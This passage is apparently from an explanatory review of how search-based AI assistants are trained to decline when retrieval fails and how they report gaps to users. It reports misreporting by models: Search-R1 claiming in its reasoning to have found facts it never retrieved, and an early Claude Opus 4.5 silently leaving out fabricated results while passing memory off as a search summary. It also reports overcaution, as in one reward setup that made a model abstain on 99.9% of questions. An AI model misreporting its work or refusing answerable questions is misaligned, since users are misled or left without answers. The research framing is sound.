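Suppose a model makes five attempts: one lucky guess, three wrong answers and one "unknown". The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the lucky guess has an advantage of 2 and each of the other four attempts has −0.5. The algorithm makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages "unknown" as much as each wrong answer.

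As intended, the reward improved Search-R1's average performance, by 41% over ordinary retrieval methods for the 7-billion-parameter version. But when Chandradevan and colleagues gave Search-R1 only no-result messages, it declined fewer than 1% of the questions. It searched about five times per question instead of three, then answered.

In 72% of its wrong runs after the message, the model claimed in its reasoning to have found something it had never seen. After four failed searches in a row, for example, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius". This is true in *Hamlet*, but it wasn't in any passage the model had retrieved. The habit probably comes from training, where the search tool always returned passages, so a sentence about what the search had found would usually follow a search. The reward checked only the final answer, so the model wasn't penalized for reporting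 false findings.

Other agents are trained with similar rewards. *ReSearch* (2025) scores how many words the answer shares with the correct one and whether the response follows the required format. This reward discourages declining even more, since a partly correct guess earns partial credit.

### GRACE and its staged reward

A reward can also depend on whether the model recognises missing evidence. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions with five passages each. They included the supporting passage in half of the cases and replaced it with a distractor in the rest. They used several search methods to make the distractors vary in difficulty.

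The model must choose between two formats. It can quote the evidence and then answer, or it can state that the passages are insufficient, recall what it knows and give a tentative answer. The reward comes in stages:

1. **Format.** A response in either format earns 0.5. Any other response earns nothing, and scoring stops.
2. **Choice.** The model earns 1 more for quoting evidence when the passages are sufficient, or for reporting a gap when they aren't. After a wrong choice, scoring stops at 0.5.
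3. **Content.** If the model correctly chose to quote evidence, it earns more for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer.

An answer from memory earns nothing extra, so the model has no incentive to rely on it. The total still favours answering when the model is unsure. Let s be the probability that the passages are sufficient and c the content reward the model can expect. The expected rewards are:

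quoting evidence = 0.5 + s(1 + c)

reporting a gap = 0.5 + (1 − s)

Quoting evidence has a higher expected reward than reporting a gap when s is above 1/(2 + c). If c is 1, the model should treat the passages as sufficient whenever it is more than one-third sure that they are. A builder who wants more caution could raise the reward for reporting a gap.

The table compares methods for training Qwen3-4B. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers. "Right" is the share of answerable questions the model got right, and "gap reported" is the share of unanswerable ones for which it said the evidence was missing, according to a judging model.

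| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: gap reported | QASPER: right | QASPER: gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, three examples in the prompt | 89.5% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| Imitation of written examples | 84.1% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Trust-Align | 11.5% | 96.6% | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 74.9% |

ARENA, another reinforcement-learning method, uses a reward that doesn't account for missing evidence, so the model learned to answer even when evidence was missing. Trust-Align, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, made the model decline almost every question on HotpotQA. GRACE had the best balance between answering and declining. On QASPER, it made the model report missing evidence 33 percentage points more often, while correct answers fell by about 5 points.

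The effect of GRACE also depends on the model's starting point. On HotpotQA, it mostly made an overcautious Llama-3.1-8B less cautious. Before training, the model reported 89% of the gaps but got only 27% of the answerable questions right. After training, it got 89% of those questions right but reported only 45% of the gaps.

Zhao and colleagues don't report false abstentions separately, so an answerable question counted as wrong could be an error or an unnecessary refusal. *DeclineCraft* separates the two by reporting both the share of answerable questions a model attempts and its accuracy on them.

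When the researchers trained the model on answerable questions paired with only the supporting passages and unanswerable ones paired with random distractors, reported gaps fell from 66% to 60% and the model quoted evidence much less accurately. Clues like those in Chen, Hua and Xiao's audit can therefore distort training as well as testing. GRACE also needs people to mark the exact supporting sentences, and the researchers tested it only on small models, without repeated runs.

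### Adjusting the reward for declining

A simpler idea is to keep the reward for correct answers and add a small, fixed one for abstention, but this can teach the model to abstain almost every time. *To Answer or to Abstain* trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. The model ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions.

The advantage formula helps explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. If the model answers wrongly in four attempts and abstains in a fifth, the average reward is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02. The abstention therefore has an advantage of 2, the same as the lucky guess in the earlier example. Early in training, when the model often fails, abstaining is also an easier way to earn a reward than completing a search with several steps.

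The researchers' method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning, sets a different reward for each question. They first estimate how often the model answers the question correctly with search, call this rate p, and set the reward for declining:

reward for declining = 1 − p^γ

The "courage" setting γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values favour answering. Suppose the model gets a question right 40% of the time, so answering earns an average reward of 0.4. With γ = 1, declining earns 0.6, so the model should decline. With γ = 0.2, declining earns only about 0.17, and the model should answer any question it gets right more than roughly 25% of the time. The method also lowers the reward if the model declines more often than expected across a batch, and raises it if the model declines too rarely.

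In the main test, the model first learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a larger model. The table converts the results with γ = 0.2 into counts per 1,000 questions from three datasets.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for declining | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 for declining | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| Reward adjusted to each question | 529 | 279 | 192 |

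The adjusted reward prevented 157 wrong answers, with a net loss of 23 correct ones. The fixed reward prevented slightly more wrong answers but lost 64 correct ones. The adjusted reward raised the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 55.9% to 66.2%.

The researchers didn't check whether the retrieved passages contained the answer each time the model declined, so it's uncertain how many of the 192 abstentions were false. The model may sometimes have declined when the answer was in the passages, even if it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

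Adding unanswerable questions to the training data gave less predictable results. When such questions made up 30% of the data, the model that had first learned from examples declined only 1.8% of test questions, while one trained from scratch declined 52.2%.

### Learning from a hinted copy

A final reward shows whether a model's decision was right but not how to reach the right one. In *KbSD*, Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026) address this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. They estimate whether the model can answer each training question from memory and whether the search returned useful evidence, then use both estimates to determine what the model should do.

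| | Useful evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable memory** | Combine memory and evidence | Answer from memory |
| **Unreliable memory** | Answer from the evidence | Decline |

The copy, called the teacher, receives these assessments as hints and writes out its reasoning. The student must reproduce that reasoning, token by token, without the hints. The student is also rewarded for its final answers and penalized for declining to answer when memory or evidence would have been enough. Letting the model answer from memory when the search fails matches Joren and colleagues' view of the ideal assistant.

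Feng and colleagues report an "unreliability rate":

unreliability rate = 1 − (answer score + share of questions declined)

Averaged over nine benchmarks, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 41.2%. It was 58.0% for the team's previous method, which had the same four categories but no teacher, and 69.3% for Search-R1.

This measure treats every abstention as a success, so the improvement could come from fewer wrong answers, more false abstentions or both. Feng and colleagues say the model remains competitive on answerable questions and rarely abstains on the easier benchmarks, but their main results table doesn't separate correct answers from abstentions. A builder would need both figures before choosing this method.

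Training can also shape what a model writes when it declines to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) teaches a small model to decline first and then either ask a clarifying question or name the missing information.

### Does training teach the model to judge the evidence?

Chen and colleagues object that rewarding a model for correct answers teaches it which questions it can answer from memory, not how to judge passages. If a model has memorized that Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969, it earns the reward for "1969" whether or not any passage contains the date. It can learn to answer questions about famous directors and decline those about obscure ones without checking the passages.

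Common ways of preparing the training data support this objection. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes earlier methods that sort questions by whether the model can answer them correctly, then train it to decline the ones it can't. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines "known" questions as those the model answered correctly before training, and neither definition refers to retrieved passages.

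Chen and colleagues' experimental evidence is less direct. They tested four methods that judge whether passages are sufficient from a generated answer, for example by measuring the model's confidence in it. They used NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. The methods ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones in only 50.3% to 52.0% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. RINSE, which doesn't use a generated answer, reached 77.3%. Confidence in an answer can therefore be a poor guide to the evidence behind it. But they hadn't trained the model that wrote the answers to abstain, so the result doesn't show what such training teaches.

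The objection applies to some methods more than others. It fits abstention-aware reinforcement learning fairly well, because p measures the model's usual success on a question, not the passages from a particular search. Even so, good passages make a correct answer more likely, so the model has some incentive to read them. KbSD accounts for both memory and evidence. The objection applies least to GRACE, although Chen and colleagues group it with the others. GRACE's reward for choosing a format depends on whether the supporting passage is present, and a correct answer from memory earns nothing extra.

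A direct test would give a trained model each question with and without the supporting passage, and report results separately for facts it remembers and facts it doesn't. If the model had learned to judge evidence, removing the passage would change its decision to answer in both groups. It would keep answering when it remembered the fact if it had learned only the limits of its own knowledge.

Further training can also weaken trained abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could make a model decline unanswerable maths problems over 80% less often. The model then gave confident answers to problems that lacked the necessary information. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost abstention, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

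That study concerned maths problems without search, and the caution that disappeared may not have come from dedicated abstention training. Still, a company that teaches an assistant to decline and later fine-tunes it for something else runs the same risk. It can reduce the risk by including some questions with missing evidence in the later training, then measuring abstention and false abstention again. If the company switches to a new model, it has to repeat the abstention training, but it can keep a no-result message from the search tool and only needs to test whether the new model follows it.

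## Telling the user what the search did not cover

An assistant that recognises a failed search still has to tell the user what the search did not cover. If it only replies "I can't help with that", the user doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, look somewhere else or give up.

### What chatbots told users in 2025

In February 2025, the Tow Center tested how eight AI search tools behave when they can't find something. Its researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, 1,600 queries in all (CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

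The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its wrong answers came with no warning. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more articles right than the free ones, but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

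Copilot, by contrast, declined more queries than it answered. None of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler, so in theory it could have reached every article. Its users were less likely to get a false answer, but they often got no answer to a question that a plain search would have settled.

Citations didn't make up for the missing warnings. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages, and DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. Users who saw a link but didn't click it might have trusted the answer more.

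These results are out of date because the companies have replaced the models. The researchers also ran each query only once, on a task that few users would set. A year later, Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on the news and found much higher accuracy, but their multiple-choice questions don't measure whether chatbots have become better at admitting that they found nothing. OpenAI's tests with a disabled search tool, described earlier, suggest that its newer models are more open about failure.

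### Results that the assistant leaves out

A user can check a wrong answer but has no way to notice when an assistant leaves something out. Anthropic found an example of this while testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, with another model acting as an auditor and writing the search results. When the user asked what Claude would most like to look up, Claude searched for research on how AI models work internally. The auditor returned invented news stories that Anthropic had shut down its own team in that field amid a scandal.

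Claude's reply didn't mention the stories. It began as if summarising recent developments and described steady progress in the field, all from memory. According to the system prompt, the user wouldn't see the search or its results.

Anthropic thinks the likely cause was training against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in a web page or other tool output to manipulate a model. This training teaches the model to ignore suspicious results. In the model's internal activity, the researchers found a pattern associated with ignoring prompt injections, but also one associated with "holding back one's true thoughts". They then had the model write 30 analyses of the conversation, and in 12 of them it noted that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

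Claude was right to distrust the stories, which were fake, but it should not have presented what it remembered as the result of a search. It could have told the user that the results looked fabricated and that the summary came from memory. Anthropic points out that users don't always need to know about an attempted injection. It also describes this as an isolated case in an unfinished model, so the example doesn't show how often such omissions happen.

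Still, the case is a reason not to leave disclosure entirely to the model. The search software already records each query and the pages it returned, so it can display that record next to the answer, whatever the model writes.

### Seven ways to report a gap

Builders have several ways to tell users about a failed search, and a reply can combine them.

| Option | What the user learns | What the system needs | What can go wrong |
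|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice | The assistant has no answer | A sign that the search failed | The user doesn't know what to do next |
| Search statement | Which sources the assistant searched and how recent they are | A log of queries and document dates | Few people read a long notice |
| Partial answer | What the sources support and which part is missing | A way to compare each part of the question with the passages | The reply omits the missing part |
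| Memory label | Which claims no source supports | Knowledge of where each claim came from | The user copies the claim without the label |
| Reason for declining | Whether the cause was an outage, a gap or a rule | An error code or a classifier | The reason is false |
| Clarifying question | Which detail the assistant needs | A judgment that the user can supply it | The user replies and the search still fails |
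| Hand-over | Who or what may have the answer | A person or a wider search that can take the question | The user waits, or private data leaves the company |

Some of these disclosures are hard to get right. A label saying that an answer came from memory is reliable after an empty search, because any definite answer must then come from memory or a guess. But when the search has returned passages, even the best detection methods can't reliably tell whether the model used them. A reason for declining is safest when the software supplies it from an error code, since models sometimes give false reasons. A statement about the search should give the dates of the documents, not the dates when a crawler collected them.

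Suppose an assistant searches a film magazine's archive for the birth year of the director of *Parasite*. It finds only one passage naming Bong Joon-ho and another about the 2019 award. The assistant could reply in four ways.

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain notice | I couldn't find an answer to your question. |
| Search statement | I searched the magazine's archive for "Parasite director born" and "Bong Joon-ho born". The newest article there is from March 2025. None of the results gave a date of birth. |
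| Partial answer | Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite* (2019). The results from the archive don't give a date of birth. |
| Memory label | Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969. This is from general knowledge, and the archive search didn't confirm it. |

The plain notice is true, but it leaves out the director's name, which the user would need to continue the search. The partial answer includes the name and shows which film the assistant had in mind, so a user who meant the 1982 horror film can correct the assistant.

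The search statement is most useful to someone who knows the archive. An editor might see at once that the magazine keeps its biographies in a separate collection. The date of the newest article doesn't matter for a question about a birth year, but it would matter a great deal for one about Bong's latest film.

The user learns the year only if the assistant supplies it from memory and labels it that way. Someone settling a bet is probably best served by the partial answer followed by the labelled year. A lawyer asking about a missing contract would be better served by the search statement.

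The wording also has to match what the assistant did. After two searches, it can accurately say "None of the results gave a date of birth," but it would have to check the whole archive before saying "The archive has no date of birth."

### A missing topic or a missing detail

A collection may have nothing on a topic, or it may cover the topic but lack the detail the user wants. The user needs to know which, because it makes sense to try a different collection in the first case, while a related document might help in the second. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) builds this distinction into a system that chooses between answering, asking the user for information and abstaining.

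In one of the paper's examples, a user asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The search finds the correct legal rule, and the assistant replies that employees qualify after two years. But the user has worked for their employer for only 14 months, and the assistant never asked how long they had worked there. No further search could find this, because it isn't in any document.

Baidya measures how incomplete a question is by counting the facts that are known and the facts that are missing:

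incompleteness = missing facts / (known facts + missing facts)

For a question about eligibility for a pension plan, the plan might be known while the user's type of employment and years of service are missing, so the share of missing facts is 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. If nothing is missing, the system should answer. If something is missing, it should ask the user for it when the user could supply it. Otherwise, it should abstain and explain whether the whole topic or only the detail is absent.

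Baidya trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to choose whether to answer, ask or abstain, using the question and a knowledge graph, a network of facts extracted from the documents. Across 5,218 test cases, the model abstained in 58.1% of those where it should have. Its F1 score, which penalises both making a choice wrongly and missing cases that called for it, was 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for abstaining and only 32.6% for asking. The model chose correctly in 78.4% of cases with a single question but only 25.6% of those that continued a conversation, partly because the training setup cut off long inputs.

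The best of three systems without this training abstained in only 13.3% of the cases where it should have. Baidya tested those systems on a different set of 900 cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. According to the paper's summary, the trained model reduced hallucinations from 42.7% to 33.8%, but the results table lists the 33.8% for one of the untrained systems.

In the paper's examples, the model handled a missing topic better than a missing detail. It correctly abstained when asked whether a contract banned reverse engineering, because the graph held nothing on the subject. When asked for Iceland's GDP, it found Iceland's location and nickname in the graph and treated these as enough to answer. The answering component then made up a figure. Baidya scores only the choice between the three actions, so the results don't show how often the system gives the right explanation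 when it abstains.

Even a correct explanation can understate what the search found. If the assistant has read the whole contract, "this contract has no clause on reverse engineering" may be the answer the user wanted.

### Default replies in commercial products

Large cloud companies sell services that answer questions from a customer's documents, and many builders will start with those services' default replies. These replies often use the same message for several different problems.

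Microsoft's Azure OpenAI On Your Data service could reply, "The requested information isn't present in the retrieved documents", and suggest another query or topic. *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* explains what to do when this message appears even though the information exists. The search may have misinterpreted what the user wanted, or it may have found the right passage and then filtered it out or ranked it too low to reach the model. The message is literally true in these cases because it refers only to the retrieved documents, but a user could easily conclude that the company has no such document.

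The service also had a setting, on by default, that limited responses to the customer's data. According to Microsoft, the model added its own knowledge when the setting was off. The troubleshooting guide warns that the setting "isn't a hard switch", so a user couldn't be sure that an answer came from the documents. The service was due to end when Azure retired the GPT-4.1 models, which Microsoft had scheduled for October 14, 2026.

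Its recommended replacement returns raw passages by default but can return a written answer instead. According to Microsoft, written answers are a preview feature in the August 2026 version of the service's programming interface. Berntson, Beck and colleagues explain in *A deep dive into how answer synthesis works and performs* that Microsoft designed the feature to give partial answers where it can. The feature replies "No relevant content was found for your query" only if the search found nothing relevant to any part of the question.

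They tested this with GPT-4.1-mini by pairing questions with three kinds of documents.

| Documents supplied | Questions answered | Relevance of answers (out of 100) | Support from documents (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything needed | 100% | 99.4 | 90.6 |
| Part of what was needed | 95.7% | 86.1 | 84.2 |
| Unrelated | 1.3% | Not scored | Not scored |

The 1.3% is encouraging, but on-topic documents without the answer would be a harder test. The team did not measure whether partial answers state what is missing. A user who asks for a product's price and warranty and gets only the price, with no mention that the warranty information is missing, may assume there is no warranty.

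The no-answer message can also wrongly suggest that the search failed when the weakness is in the model. In another of the team's tests, GPT-4.1 attempted 96.7% of questions, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano attempted 73.3%. If both models received the same passages, the smaller model reported finding no relevant content on at least 23 of every 100 questions that the larger one attempted to answer.

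Amazon's Bedrock Knowledge Bases service may give an even vaguer reply: "Sorry, I am unable to assist you with this request." AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists six possible causes in *How do I troubleshoot the "Sorry, I am unable to assist you…"*: missing or unsynchronised data, an unclear question, overly narrow search settings, the model's limitations, a security filter, and an unclear prompt template. The apology sounds like a refusal on policy grounds, so a user whose company forgot to upload its files may think the question was forbidden. The user also can't follow the advice for finding the cause, because it is meant for developers, who can open the service's console.

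When Google's enterprise search skips an answer, it can return a code for the reason. Google's *Discovery Engine v1 API* defines these codes, and a separate documentation page, *Class AnswerSkippedReason (0.18.0)*, also lists the ones for irrelevant results and for answers without good support. The last column below suggests how a developer could turn five of the reasons into replies.

| Reason | When Google skips the answer | Possible reply to the user |
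|---|---|---|
| No relevant content | The results contain nothing relevant | The search found nothing on this topic. |
| Out of domain | No result is highly relevant | This collection may not cover your question. Here is where else to look. |
| Low-grounded answer | The system can't produce a well-supported answer | These documents are related, but they don't settle the question. |
| No clear intent | The question's purpose is unclear | What would you like to know about this? |
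| Customer policy violation | The question breaks a rule set by the company using the service | Company rules prevent an answer here. |

The builder's settings affect whether the search codes appear. If a builder sets the filter for low-relevance content to "false", the service uses every search result, however irrelevant, to write its answer, according to Google's *AnswerGenerationSpec*.

Another Google tool, part of its Gemini API, always tries to answer from the supplied passages but adds an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct and supported. As of September 2025, Google's *Method* page for this tool suggested two responses to a low probability, with 0.5 as a starting threshold. The application could tell the user that it couldn't answer, or pass the question to a general model that answers from its own knowledge. Answering from memory is disputed, and the user won't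 know that the source has changed unless the application labels the answer.

In April 2020, Google Search began showing some US users the notice "It looks like there aren't any great matches for your search". Google explained that sometimes the web doesn't have the information. The results still appeared below the notice, along with tips for a better query (9to5Google, 2020). Chandradevan and colleagues similarly placed a warning above weak passages, but it did little to stop language models from using them. A person searching Google can at least open the pages and judge them. In a chatbot, the model reads the results for the user, so the user sees the warning only if the model includes it in its reply.

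### How people react to doubt

A notice helps only if it changes what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with those answers less often and got more questions right. They seem to have accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

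More caution doesn't always help. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran a randomised experiment on a representative US sample. Highlighting the AI's confidence, whether high or low, made people less willing to trust and share its answers. Links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

A signal that lowers trust in good and bad answers alike leads users to dismiss some correct information without helping them identify errors. This is a reason to tie a warning to a specific failed search instead of placing a general disclaimer under every answer. The finding on citations also suggests that an assistant shouldn't cite off-target passages when it answers from memory, because the links would probably offset some of the doubt a warning creates. But neither experiment tested a statement of what a search had covered or a partial answer that identifies the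 missing part, so the best wording for those is still a matter of judgment.

### Warning the user or withholding the answer

If a detector flags a search as a likely failure, the assistant can withhold its answer or show it with a warning. Withholding blocks every wrong answer that the detector catches, but it also blocks correct answers when the detector raises a false alarm. A warning keeps those correct answers available but helps only users who pay attention to it.

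The earlier example of a detector shows how these compare. Out of 1,000 questions, it caught 37 that the index couldn't answer and raised false alarms on 45 that it could. Let k be the penalty for a wrong answer and h the share of users who respond to a warning by checking the answer, keeping it if it is right and discarding it if it is wrong. If checking costs nothing, the changes in score are:

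withholding = 37k − 45

warning = 37k · h

The warning is better when h is greater than 1 − 45/(37k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Share of users who must check for a warning to be better |
|---|---|
| 1 point | Any share |
| 2 points | More than 39% |
| 4 points | More than 70% |
| 9 points | More than 86% |

For trivia, where an error does little harm, showing the answer with a warning is the better choice. When an error could do serious harm, the warning has to get most users to check the answer, and expecting that seems optimistic. In the Pew study mentioned at the start, Google users almost never clicked the links in AI summaries. Those summaries didn't warn about a failed search, so more users might check when a warning appears, but it would have to be far more. Checking also takes time, which makes warnings somewhat less attractive than they appear in the table.

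A builder can also reduce what users lose when an answer is withheld by showing them the passages without a written answer, as Microsoft's replacement service does by default. After a false alarm, the user can still find the answer by reading. If each false alarm then subtracts a fifth of a point instead of a whole one, withholding gains 148 − 9 = 139 points at a penalty of 4, up from 103, and a warning would have to work on 94% of users to do better. This assumes that people reading off-target passages don't reach the same wrong answers that the model produces. That assumption is more likely to hold if a notice above the passages states which fact is missing from them.
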